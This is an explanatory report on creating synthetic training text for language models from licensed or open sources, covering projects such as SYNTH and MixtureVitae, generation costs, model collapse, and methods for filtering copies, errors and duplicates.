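Changing the genre does not guarantee variety. The French company Pleias built a synthetic corpus called SYNTH, and *It's All Training* (2026) reports that a single large model kept using similar phrasings even when its instructions rotated. Pleias instead trained a smaller model only to write questions. For each question, software randomly picks the kind of question, its difficulty, the language and the type of person asking. One paragraph on photosynthesis might produce an expert's comparison of two kinds of plant and a beginner's muddled question about why leaves are green.

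Rewording existing documents is now a very common method, and the exact instructions matter legally. Niklaus and colleagues reprint a prompt from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC project that includes the instruction to "retain examples, explanations of reasoning processes, and supporting evidence". A model following that prompt would keep the biology textbook's bakery analogy. Another prompt is for continuing a text in the same style, which for the lighthouse novel would mean writing more of the novel. A prompt for a table of the main data points is safer because a table can hold less of the author's expression.

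Developers can also reword the same document several times. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrites each web page repeatedly in the style of a Wikipedia article, and the researchers mix the rewrites with the originals. This gets more training text out of a small library, but each extra version adds to the risk of copying the source too closely.

Math problems are easier to generate safely because a program can work out the answer. In a template such as "A plant makes 12 grams of sugar an hour. How much does it make in 7 hours?", software replaces the numbers and recalculates the answer, and a language model writes the explanation. Pleias expanded about 3,000 templates this way.

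### SYNTH

Pleias started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. About 50,000 are on subjects that Wikipedia's editors list as important, and the rest cover law, medicine and chemistry. Pleias also added several thousand pages from Wikibooks, mostly about cooking.

Pleias first collected about 81,000 sample outputs from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and used them to tune smaller models, mainly Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The tuned models then wrote the corpus. One turned each passage into about 100 questions. Another received a question, the original passage and a related passage, and wrote out its reasoning and an answer. Pleias used Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 for arithmetic. A fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, to teach models trained on SYNTH not to answer everything confidently.

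SYNTH contains almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages. Pleias trained several models on it alone, with no separate post-training. They trailed Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B by 4.7 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points on open-ended ones. That is impressive because Alibaba trained its model on about 36 trillion tokens, while Pleias used 50 to 200 billion for each of its own.

Wikipedia's license lets anyone adapt its articles but requires them to release adaptations on similar terms. Pleias chose a license for SYNTH without that requirement. The difference matters only if some of the synthetic text is close enough to an article to count as an adaptation. That is possible because the models that wrote SYNTH's answers had the article's paragraphs in their prompts.

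### MixtureVitae and the open human corpora

*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) combines human and synthetic text into a 211-billion-token corpus designed to reduce legal risk. The human part includes Wikipedia, scientific papers, company filings, patents and open-source code. The synthetic part includes reworded web pages, worked math problems and sample instructions with responses.

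The legal basis for using the data varies by source. Work by the US federal government is generally free of copyright, but about 11 billion tokens come from other governments' websites, for which the researchers rely on fair use and the EU's data-mining exception. The code comes from projects with a permissive license at the top level, though individual files in a project can be under different terms.

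Two corpora show what human text a developer can collect under open terms. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all either in the public domain or under licenses that let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The two seven-billion-parameter Comma models that its makers trained on this text performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama at that size. Common Corpus has about two trillion tokens, mostly in English and French, and Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues call it the largest open dataset for pre-training. It includes scientific articles, government documents, code, and old books and newspapers, according to the AI Alliance.

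Nguyen and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The table gives results for grade-school math and basic Python programming.

| Training text | Math problems solved (GSM8K) | Programming tasks solved (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|
| MixtureVitae | 53% | 38% |
| Common Pile (the Comma training mix) | 6% | 22% |
| Common Corpus | 2% | 5% |
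| DCLM, a filtered web corpus | 2% | 1% |

The instruction and math data, much of it synthetic, explain most of the lead. In a smaller experiment, the math score fell from 47% to 3% when the researchers removed those parts, but only to 41% when they removed the web text. The score did not fall much when they removed test questions that overlapped with the training text, so the model had not simply memorized answers. But MixtureVitae also contains the official practice problems for the math test, so the model was trained on a kind of question that was rare in the other models' training data.

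Models trained on MixtureVitae had a much higher average score on ten broader tests than models trained on the other openly licensed corpora, but models trained on the best web corpora scored highest.

### From phi to Trinity

Microsoft popularized synthetic training text with its phi models. In 2023 it trained phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, mostly on synthetic textbooks, and the model matched much larger ones on benchmarks. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, created Cosmopedia, an open corpus based on the same recipe. Both corpora were repetitive because they relied heavily on the textbook format, and Microsoft added selected web text back to the training data for later phi models.

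Microsoft's 2024 report on Phi-4 explains part of the reason. Its researchers trained 13-billion-parameter test models on synthetic text alone and compared them with an earlier phi model whose training data also included web text. The synthetic-only models were better at programming and math but scored about 15 points lower on a trivia test.

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than eight trillion synthetic tokens that the data company DatologyAI generated for Arcee AI's models. About 6.5 trillion came from rewording web text, one trillion were in languages other than English, and 800 billion were code. Arcee trained its largest model on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a 20-trillion-token mix. If all the synthetic text went into that mix, it made up about 40% of it. The project shows that a developer can produce enough synthetic text for a large modern model, but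 this text was mainly made by rewording, the method that keeps the closest link to its sources.

### Same model, same amount of text

It is hard to judge training text by comparing finished models, because the models also differ in size, design and cost. Niklaus and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text, each on about 21 billion tokens. They used a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to reword educational pages from FineWeb, a scraped web corpus, into four formats.

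| Format | Synthetic text alone | Half synthetic, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables with a question | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

The original pages scored 11.8, so every format improved on the text it came from, even without human writing mixed in. DCLM, the strongest web corpus in the comparison, scored 13.8. Only the math format clearly beat DCLM on its own, but all four formats did when the researchers mixed in web text. Repeat runs with different random starting points typically varied by less than half a point, so most of these differences are probably real.

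The same team used this method with a better generator to produce FinePhrase, an open corpus of 486 billion tokens. Its best format, tables, scored 17.2 when mixed with web text.

SYNTH did badly in this comparison, scoring 10.0. But it came out well ahead in Pleias's own test, which compared three 600-million-parameter models with the same design and number of training steps. The model trained on SYNTH got 42% of multiple-choice questions right. The one trained on Wikipedia articles got about 26% and the one trained on educational PDFs about 25%, barely better than guessing among four options.

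The tests measured different things. Pleias asked its models direct questions, the format used throughout SYNTH. The other models had trained on ordinary prose, followed by brief post-training on questions and answers. Niklaus and colleagues showed each model a few examples and used a format closer to completing a text, with no time to reason. Their models also trained on about an eighth as much text. SYNTH seems to be an efficient way to teach a small model to answer questions, but it is not a better general replacement for web text.

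Experiments at this size can't settle how a much larger model would behave. Niklaus and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with models of up to 6.2 billion parameters and found similar patterns, but the leading commercial models are far bigger and are trained for much longer.

### How much human text to include

Niklaus and colleagues also varied the share of synthetic text from 10% to 90%. Every mixture beat DCLM alone, and scores peaked at 16.8 with 60% to 80% synthetic text. They cite a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues, who trained more than 1,000 models and found that about 30% synthetic text greatly sped up learning. Neither figure is a safe default, because the best share probably depends on the quality of the synthetic text and the model's intended use.

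The quality of the human text also matters. When the synthetic half was tutorials, adding DCLM or good educational pages gave a score of 14.3, while adding low-quality web pages gave 13.6. Adding Cosmopedia, another synthetic corpus, gave 13.0, which was worse than adding even low-quality human text.

If the developer adds its purchased novels to the second model's training text, the second model learns directly from the lighthouse novel after all. If it adds scraped web pages, it takes on the legal risk it was trying to avoid. Common Corpus and the Common Pile are better options, and together they have more than enough text to make up 20% to 40% of a corpus of one or two trillion tokens. But their old newspapers and government documents differ a lot from modern web pages and may not supply the same everyday knowledge.

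### Where the models lag and where they lead

Rare facts are the clearest weakness. Pleias asked its largest model "What do you know about…?" for 500 subjects that were in its seed articles and 600 that were not. The model declined to answer for 20% of the first group and 67% of the second. Of the checkable claims in its answers, 82% were correct for the first group and 62% for the second. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token, declined for 7% of the second group, and 81% of its checkable claims about that group were correct.

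Pleias's model did better on the subjects covered by its training data. Wikipedia supported 46% of its claims about them, compared with 33% for OLMoE, which was trained on about 100 times as many tokens. So a synthetic corpus can teach a model a body of knowledge very efficiently, but the developer has to choose which subjects to cover.

Covering recent events is a similar problem. Pleias included a small set of extra documents partly to cover developments after its copy of Wikipedia was made. A developer with a library of used books would have a much larger gap to fill, because many of the books would be decades old. It could license recent news or let the second model search the web, though searching raises its own legal questions.

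Models trained on synthetic text also do worse on tests of everyday common sense. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of an ordinary situation, and in PIQA it answers questions about how to do simple physical tasks. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, models trained on DCLM beat those trained on any of the reworded formats on both tests. The researchers suggest that synthetic text is less varied than natural writing.

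That variety can matter more than following instructions. Niklaus and colleagues compared 1,000 math texts from each of two generators, Qwen3 and SmolLM2. All of Qwen3's texts included both a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. But 115 of Qwen3's texts began with identical wording, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. The models trained on SmolLM2's more varied output were better.

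None of these tests measures whether a model can write a good novel. The creative part of SYNTH consists largely of constrained exercises, such as poems with a particular layout or texts that avoid a certain letter. These seem like poor training for writing novels, so a developer that wants its second model to write fiction should test the model's prose directly.

Specialist products look more promising. Pleias generated 460 million synthetic tokens from about 93 million tokens of telecommunications text, roughly the length of 200 long textbooks. Further training on the synthetic tokens raised its 600-million-parameter model's score on a telecommunications test from 42% to 57%. A company that licensed 200 biology textbooks might improve a biology tutor in much the same way.

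### What did the generators learn from?

MixtureVitae requires synthetic text to start from permissively licensed or public-domain material and to come from a model with a permissive license. That license covers how developers may use the model but not the data it was trained on, so a company can put a permissive license on a model that it trained on pirated books. The rule is also difficult to apply consistently. MixtureVitae includes MetaMathQA, whose makers reworded math problems with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model that has never had a permissive license.

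SYNTH has a similar weakness. Its seed articles have a clear license, but Gemini, Gemma and Qwen were all trained on large collections that include web text, and none of their makers has shown that it had permission to use all of it. Any of the three models could insert a memorized sentence that is not in the Wikipedia article. Google also bans using Gemini to build competing models, which could affect a developer that copied this recipe, and under Google's Gemma license, a model trained on Gemma's output can count as a derivative of Gemma.

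SmolLM2 generated FinePhrase. Hugging Face, which made SmolLM2, has published details of the model's training text, which makes the model easier to investigate, but much of that text came from scraped web pages.

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) is closer to this route in that it uses no outside generator. The researchers find pairs of related documents in a corpus, train a model to write one document from the other, and use that model to expand the same corpus. In one example, the model starts from a factual page about a 1984 film and writes new pages of opinion and anecdotes about the film and its remake. Training on the expanded corpus worked better than repeating the original. The corpus was scraped, but a developer could apply the same method to licensed text.

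At 120,000 tokens per book, the 100,000 books in the running example contain 12 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 600 million parameters. But Hugging Face trained SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens. The books alone would therefore make a weak first model, and the developer would need to add openly licensed text. The Comma models suggest that this is feasible.

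The first model does not have to be huge. Niklaus and colleagues found that a version of Gemma with 27 billion parameters produced slightly worse training text than one with 1 billion, although one with 270 million was clearly too small. But their prompts included the source page. A model given only a topic has to rely on facts it learned in training, so topic-only prompts, which are legally safer, probably require a larger first model.

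The developer would also have to replace the 81,000 sample outputs that Pleias got from Gemini. These averaged about 1,600 tokens each. Paying people $50 per sample to write them all would cost about $4 million. Using fewer samples or asking volunteers could reduce that cost, but might not eliminate it.

### An image model trained on licensed pictures

In 2023, Aaron Gokaslan and colleagues trained a family of image generators called CommonCanvas on about 70 million pictures under Creative Commons licenses. Human judges rated the largest version about as good as Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on a much bigger scraped collection.

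Most of the pictures had no useful captions, so the researchers generated captions with another model, BLIP-2, which had been trained partly on scraped pictures. The photographs in CommonCanvas are licensed, but the captions, like the text in SYNTH, depend indirectly on scraped data.

A corpus can also contain synthetic material that the developer didn't seek out. Adobe trained its Firefly image generator mainly on pictures from its own stock library, along with openly licensed and public-domain works. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of the training pictures were AI-generated, including some from Midjourney, because contributors had uploaded them to the library. A developer buying recent books could have the same problem, since some of them may contain text from other companies' models.

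### What generation costs

A model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it writes. Generating T tokens with a model of N parameters therefore takes about 2 × N × T operations. For a trillion tokens from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, that is:

2 × 1.7 billion × 1 trillion = 3.4 × 10²¹ operations

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second. At 20% of that speed, the rate *It's All Training* assumes in its own accounting, the job takes about 4,800 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip).

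The next table compares that formula with figures from actual projects, scaled to a trillion tokens. Niklaus and colleagues collected most of the reported figures. REWIRE is another corpus of reworded web text. The last column is based on an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour.

| Project | Parameters used per token | GPU-hours by the formula | GPU-hours at the reported rate | Cost at the reported rate |
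|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase (SmolLM2) | 1.7 billion | 4,800 | 30,000 | $76,000 |
| SYNTH (mainly Gemma 3) | 12 billion | 34,000 | 77,000 | $190,000 |
| Cosmopedia (Mixtral) | 13 billion | 36,000 | over 400,000 | over $1 million |
| REWIRE (Llama 3.3) | 70 billion | 197,000 | 880,000 | $2.2 million |

Generation took two to eleven times as long as the formula predicts. The formula leaves out reading the prompt, which can be as long as the output when a model rewords a page. Chips also run well below their top speed when generating text one token at a time, because they spend much of the time fetching the model's weights from memory. FinePhrase used about 3% of the chips' theoretical capacity.

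The final version of SYNTH took 6,145 GPU-hours, but the whole project, including experiments, took 16,044. Training one 600-million-parameter model on the corpus took 843. For a small model, generating the text can take much more compute than training on it, though the developer can reuse the corpus for later models.

But a larger second model can take more compute to train than its data takes to generate. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a seven-billion-parameter model would need around 59,000 GPU-hours to train on a trillion tokens at the same 20% rate, about twice what it would take to generate those tokens with SmolLM2.

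Some groups have far more computing time. The nonprofit LAION received a 2026 award of 4.56 million node-hours on a Spanish supercomputer for a synthetic data project, according to EuroHPC JU's *LAIONsynthscale* page. Each node has four chips, so the award comes to about 18 million GPU-hours, over 1,200 times what FinePhrase used. It covers images and other media as well as text.

Computing is unlikely to be the main obstacle for most developers. Even at REWIRE's rate, a trillion tokens would cost less than a third of the $7.5 million needed to buy and scan 500,000 books. At FinePhrase's rate, they would cost about 1% of the $7.5 million.

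## What does it take to verify and prune a synthetic corpus?

A developer can't train its second model on everything the first one generates. Some of the text copies the source works, some is wrong, and some repeats what thousands of other texts already contain. It may also include questions from the benchmarks the developer plans to test the second model on, which would inflate the scores.

Models copy their training data often enough to matter, even when nobody is trying to make them. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared 200,000 texts generated by three open models with everything those models had trained on. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, 0.4% to 0.9% of the texts contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training data. The share was 1.4% to 2.8% when the prompt was a sentence from an unseen document that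 resembled the training data. With no prompt, it ranged from 1.9% to 41.4%, though most of those matches were software licenses, code and other boilerplate. The researchers didn't test prompts that name only a topic, the kind this route would mostly use.

Errors in synthetic data can be as basic as a missing answer. In *QVAC Genesis III*, Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) had a model write multiple-choice questions for a 191-billion-token corpus about science and math. About 15% of the raw questions failed a format check, for example because they had the wrong number of fields. That check would not have caught a question with the wrong answer marked as correct.

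### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, made many people doubt that synthetic training text could work at all. The paper reported that when each model in a series trains on the output of the one before, the models first lose the rare parts of the original data, and later ones produce text that has little in common with that data. The researchers called this model collapse.

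Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia text and had it write a continuation of every 64-token block. They trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. It started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original text. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, the models got only slightly worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

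Rare material disappears because a finite sample can miss it. Suppose one in a million of the first model's texts would mention an unusual desert plant. If the developer generates 100,000 texts, there is a 90% chance that none of them mentions the plant, in which case the second model can't learn about it from that corpus. With ten million texts, the chance falls to about 0.005%.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained series of small language models on short children's stories. Later models got steadily worse when each model's output replaced the previous dataset, but did as well as the first or better when the researchers added the output to all the earlier data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data but not of human writing in particular.

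The paper also explains the difference with a simple statistical model. If new data replaces old, every generation adds the same amount of error. If the developer keeps everything, generation *i* adds at most about 1/*i*² as much as the first. If the developer discards the old data but makes each synthetic dataset larger than the last, generation *i* adds about 1/*i* as much. The table shows the total error as a multiple of the first generation's.

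| Generations | Replace the data | Replace it with ever larger synthetic datasets | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The last column never exceeds about 1.64, while the other two grow without limit.

Researchers still disagree about how far this result extends. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites arguments that keeping old data only delays collapse and that developers may need fresh human data in every round. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the human share of the data shrinks toward zero, but also constructs artificial cases in which they collapse very quickly. Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "model collapse", which, according to *Position* (2025), researchers use in conflicting senses, sometimes within one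 paper.

The danger of collapse is much smaller for this route than for a long series of models, because the first model learns from people's writing and only one generation of synthetic text follows. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model trained only on synthetic data need not collapse if its generator learned only from stable sources. The risk would grow if the developer used the second model to write a corpus for a third. The developer could avoid that by using the first model again, or by mixing openly licensed human text into each corpus.

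Verification should also include watching for early signs of model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists a falling number of distinct word sequences and worse performance on rare subjects. It also warns against generating text at a low "temperature", a setting that makes the software stick to the most likely tokens and so keeps unusual material out of the corpus.

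### How good does a checker have to be?

Keeping human data is one defense against collapse, and rejecting bad output is another. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how reliable the rejection has to be. Suppose a first model answers questions that have two possible answers, and gets a share *p* of them wrong. A checker keeps a share φ of the correct answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones. The kept data then contains (1 − *p*)φ correct answers for every *p*ψ wrong ones. The correct answers are in the majority if

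p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, a simple model trained on the kept answers reaches 100% accuracy below this limit and 0% above it.

| Illustrative checker | Correct answers kept (φ) | Wrong answers kept (ψ) | Highest error rate it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Mediocre | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Good | 90% | 1% | 99% |

A checker can therefore be useful despite making many mistakes, as long as it keeps correct answers more often than wrong ones. But this sharp limit depends on unlimited data and only two possible answers. In a real corpus, if the first model always gives the same wrong date for a discovery and the checker can't detect the error, every text on the subject will repeat it.

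The researchers tested the idea on a math task, finding the eigenvalues of small matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). Their generator got within 1% of the right answer 20% of the time. It could often produce a good answer without being able to pick it out. When it produced 50 candidates per problem, at least one was right 60% of the time, but the candidate it rated likeliest was right only 19% of the time.

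They then trained new models on up to ten million of the generator's answers. When the answers weren't checked, the new models were worse than the generator, even though they had 50 times as much data. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The new models overtook the generator once the limit in the formula reached about 0.65, which corresponds to a checker that keeps every correct answer but lets through about half of the wrong ones.

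In a news-summary experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a set of articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. New models trained on the eighth of its summaries that best matched the human ones did better than models trained on all the human summaries. But when Llama 3, the better summarizer, selected the summaries, the new models did about as well as with a random selection. Llama 2 was better than Llama 3 at selecting from Llama 2's summaries. A developer should therefore test a checker on the text it will judge, and not assume that the strongest model available is the best checker.

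The best selection in that experiment relied on human summaries of the same articles. A developer generating new explanations of photosynthesis has no such reference text.

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the 10% of its output that a checker rated best. With a strong checker, its images became almost as realistic as those of a generator trained on 60,000 real pictures. Weaker checkers stopped helping early or made the images worse. According to the paper's theory, the generator's output moves over time toward what the checker favors, including its mistakes. The strong checker had been trained on 60,000 real images, so the improvement came indirectly from real data.

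### Exact matches with the source works

The theory above is about errors, so it doesn't cover copied pages, which can be accurate. To find those, the developer has to compare the synthetic text with the books.

The simplest comparison is a search for identical sequences of words. Barmina and colleagues indexed word sequences of every length in the training data. For each position in a new text, their software finds the longest sequence that also occurs in the training data. It then keeps the matches with the least common words and retrieves the documents they came from.

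Their largest index covered about six trillion tokens, took up 52 terabytes and needed 60,000 to 70,000 processor-hours to build. At the same rate, the running example's 100,000 books, which contain 12 billion tokens, would need roughly 100 gigabytes and 120 to 140 processor-hours, which even a small company could afford. Newer software should make this cheaper. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index that builds 18 times faster than the previous best software of its type and uses less than a third of the memory.

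The developer has to decide how long a match must be before it counts. In Barmina and colleagues' study, everyday prompts that did not appear as whole sentences in the training data still shared sequences with it. These averaged about seven tokens, and the longest was 49. A limit of ten tokens would therefore reject much text that was not copied, while a limit of 50 would miss short copied passages.

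Developers who screen training data for benchmark questions often look for 13 matching words in a row. *MiST* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, describes first converting the text to lowercase and removing punctuation so that formatting differences don't hide a match. Changing a word can still hide a match, and if a copied story renames a detective who is mentioned every dozen words, no 13-word run will match the original.

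*Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) reports an audit of synthetic social-work records for copying. The generator had seen real case notes as examples, and the researchers compared each synthetic note with the examples used for it, 18,822 pairs in all. The longest shared sequence was eight tokens, which the paper treats as evidence against copying but not as a formal guarantee.

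### Near copies

To catch a copy with a few changed words, the developer can measure how many short word sequences two passages share. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of sequences found in both passages by the number found in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The invented sentences "the keeper climbed the iron stairs before dawn" and "the keeper climbed the iron stairs after dark" each contain six three-word sequences. They share four, such as "the keeper climbed", out of eight distinct sequences in total, so their similarity is 4/8, or 0.5. Identical passages score 1.

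Comparing a billion synthetic texts with every passage in 100,000 books this way would take far too long. MinHash makes it practical by giving each passage a short signature. A hash function turns every word sequence in a passage into an arbitrary number, and the software keeps only the smallest. When two passages are hashed with the same function, the chance that their smallest numbers match equals their Jaccard similarity. This is because every sequence in either passage is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the two results match only if that sequence is in both. Repeating this with 64 hash functions gives each passage a signature of 64 numbers, and the share that match between two passages estimates their similarity.

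The software can then avoid most comparisons by splitting each signature into groups of numbers and comparing two documents only when a whole group matches. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a small model whose training data went through this process, with 64 numbers and about 16 groups for each document. If each group holds four numbers, the software will find 99.98% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8, 64% of those at 0.5 and 3% of those at 0.2. More groups would catch looser copies but require more comparisons.

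The developer also has to cut the books into passages about as long as the synthetic texts it is checking. Otherwise, a text that copies one 300-word page from a 90,000-word novel would have a similarity score of only about 0.003 against the whole novel.

It also has to choose a cutoff that suits the material. *Agent-R²* (2026) reports that two different issues of the same US Treasury bulletin score 0.36, because government bulletins reuse a lot of wording. The same score for two unrelated crime stories would be very suspicious.

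An average similarity score can hide individual copies. *CHIMERA* (2026) finds each synthetic question's closest match in a benchmark and averages the scores, which came out at or near zero. That is reasonable evidence about leakage across a whole dataset, but it is not enough for copyright. If one text in a thousand were a complete copy and the rest had nothing in common with the books, the average would be only 0.001, so the developer needs a list of the closest matches.

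### Searching by meaning

A thorough paraphrase shares few word sequences with its source. To find such paraphrases, the developer can use an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Software then searches for the closest lists.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, compared matching by embeddings with matching by characters. In one example, a model reproduced a math problem from its training data with different wrong answers in the multiple-choice options. The character score was 0.699, below the usual cutoff of 0.9 for a match, while the embedding score was 0.986. They estimate that character matching missed at least nine-tenths of the training examples the model had effectively repeated.

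Meaning-based search has the opposite weakness, because copyright protects expression, not meaning. Two teachers may independently explain photosynthesis in much the same way, and an embedding model could score their explanations as very similar. If the developer discarded every close match, it would remove much of the biology it wanted to teach. Embeddings are more useful for listing suspicious pairs, which a person or another model can compare for shared examples, structure and phrasing.

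None of these searches reliably finds a copied plot, since the clues and revelations of a crime novel may be spread over hundreds of pages. A developer can at least search its synthetic fiction for the names of characters in the source novels, which is cheap but misses a detective who has the same habits under a new name.

### What a filter leaves behind

Even an excellent filter leaves many copies in a large corpus. Suppose 0.1% of a billion synthetic documents are near copies, and a filter catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the clean documents. The filter would miss 10,000 near copies and wrongly flag about 10 million clean documents.

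| | Near copies | Clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Discarded | 990,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Kept | 10,000 | 989,010,000 |

About ten of every eleven discarded documents are clean. Replacing those ten million clean documents, at 1,000 tokens each, would cost about $1,900 at the rate reported for SYNTH, a synthetic corpus built from Wikipedia articles. The 10,000 remaining copies could cost much more, since statutory damages start at $750 for each registered work. The developer should therefore prefer a strict filter, even if it discards many clean documents.

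Strict filtering has its limits because the false alarms aren't random. They are mostly standard definitions, well-known quotations and common ways of stating a fact, so the second model may learn less about the things that every textbook covers. The developer can compensate by generating more text on those subjects.

A second filter helps only if it has different weaknesses. If two filters each missed 1% of copies independently, only 100 of the million copies would remain. But two filters that both look for matching words tend to miss the same paraphrases.

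### Running code, checking proofs and using model judges

Software can test some text for correctness by running a program against a set of tests, comparing a math answer with a known solution, or checking a formal proof line by line. These are the most dependable checks available, but they cover only part of a corpus. A program can pass weak tests and still be wrong. It can also pass when it is a word-for-word copy of someone else's code, and copied code is especially likely to pass because it already worked for its author.

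Some filters can only check synthetic examples that have known answers. The medical corpus in *MeditronFO* (2026) included 214,648 synthetic questions and answers before filtering. A search for benchmark questions removed 59 and two further filters removed about 30,000, leaving 184,540, or 86%. The corpus also included 24,061 synthetic patient cases without known answers, which the two further filters couldn't process, so nearly all of them stayed in.

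For ordinary prose, developers usually ask another model to judge the text. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had one model judge outlines for synthetic textbooks before another wrote the books. The judge approved 91.8% of 249,000 outlines, but only 60% of encyclopedia-style outlines for high-school readers. The second model wrote three books from each approved outline, using an average of about 1.7 minutes of GPU time per book. Rejecting the other outlines early therefore saved roughly 1,800 GPU-hours.

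Judging the outlines made less difference than the approval rate might suggest. The researchers also had books written from 200 rejected outlines, and these scored only 0.25 points lower on a ten-point scale than books from approved outlines. Another model gave the scores, so they don't prove how useful the books would be for training.

A model judge may miss a factual error that is stated confidently, particularly if it learned the same error. It also can't be relied on to detect copying, because a page copied from the lighthouse novel is well written and would probably score highly. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), selecting strictly for quality often speeds up the loss of variety, because the selected texts tend to resemble each other.

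### Sampling by hand

People can catch things that software misses, but they can read only a tiny part of a large corpus. Suppose reviewers check *n* randomly chosen documents and find no copies. The formula for repeated sampling, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the chance of that result if a share *p* of the documents are copies. It equals 5% when

p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no copies in 3,000 documents, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the corpus is copied. In a corpus of a billion documents, that could still be about a million copies.

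The filtered corpus in the example above has about one copy in 99,000 documents. Reviewers who read 3,000 of them would have only a 3% chance of seeing one. To have a 95% chance, they would need to read about 300,000. At two minutes per document, that would take 10,000 hours and cost $300,000 at $30 an hour.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every copy they see. Nobody remembers the contents of 100,000 books, so software should show reviewers the closest source passages next to each synthetic text.

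Reviewers' time is usually better spent on documents the filters flagged. Vitabile and colleagues checked by hand 190 apparent matches with a reading test, and all were false alarms. The developer could also plant known paraphrases of its books in the corpus and count how many the filters catch. That would measure the 99% in the example directly, at least for the kinds of paraphrase it planted.

### Removing duplicates and test questions

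The developer also has to compare the synthetic texts with each other. Repeated text wastes computing time, and the second model is more likely to memorize it, so a missed near copy does more harm if it appears in the corpus fifty times.

*MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes a common way to deduplicate data for small models, which is to remove identical documents first and then use embeddings to remove those with nearly the same meaning. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) describes a filter for stock phrases that discards any document containing a five-word sequence found in more than 5% of the corpus. This works well for a varied corpus, but in one about photosynthesis it might discard every text containing "plants use sunlight to make".

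A low duplicate count doesn't prove that a corpus is varied. Vitabile and colleagues found only 1,729 near duplicates among 159.6 million documents, but they compared long sequences, so a few changed words would prevent a match. Texts that make the same points in the same order with different wording would not be counted as duplicates.

Benchmark questions are easier to find because there are relatively few. *MiST* uses 27,201 benchmark passages, whereas the running example has 100,000 whole books. Filtering usually removes little. Vitabile and colleagues confirmed 17 contaminated documents, Tao and colleagues flagged about 0.07% of tokens, and the filter in *MobileLLM-R2* removed 0.4%.

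### Acceptance rates and costs

The share of text that survives checking varies widely, partly because developers check for different things.

| Project | What the developers checked | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Textbook outlines, with a model judge | 92% |
| *MeditronFO* | Synthetic medical questions and answers | 86% |
| Vitabile and colleagues | Format of multiple-choice questions | about 85% |
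| *L20-Edu-135M* | Quality and repetition, in a mix of web, educational and generated text | 31% |
| Yi and colleagues | Realism of images | 10%, set in advance |

None of these rates comes from searching for passages copied from a library of books, so a developer taking this approach would have to measure its own rate.

Rejected text still costs money to write and check:

cost per kept token = (generation + checking) / acceptance rate

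As an illustration, suppose generation costs $0.19 per million tokens, which is SYNTH's rate, and checking costs an assumed $0.05.

| Acceptance rate | Cost per million kept tokens | Cost of a trillion kept tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | $0.28 | $280,000 |
| 31% | $0.77 | $770,000 |
| 10% | $2.40 | $2.4 million |

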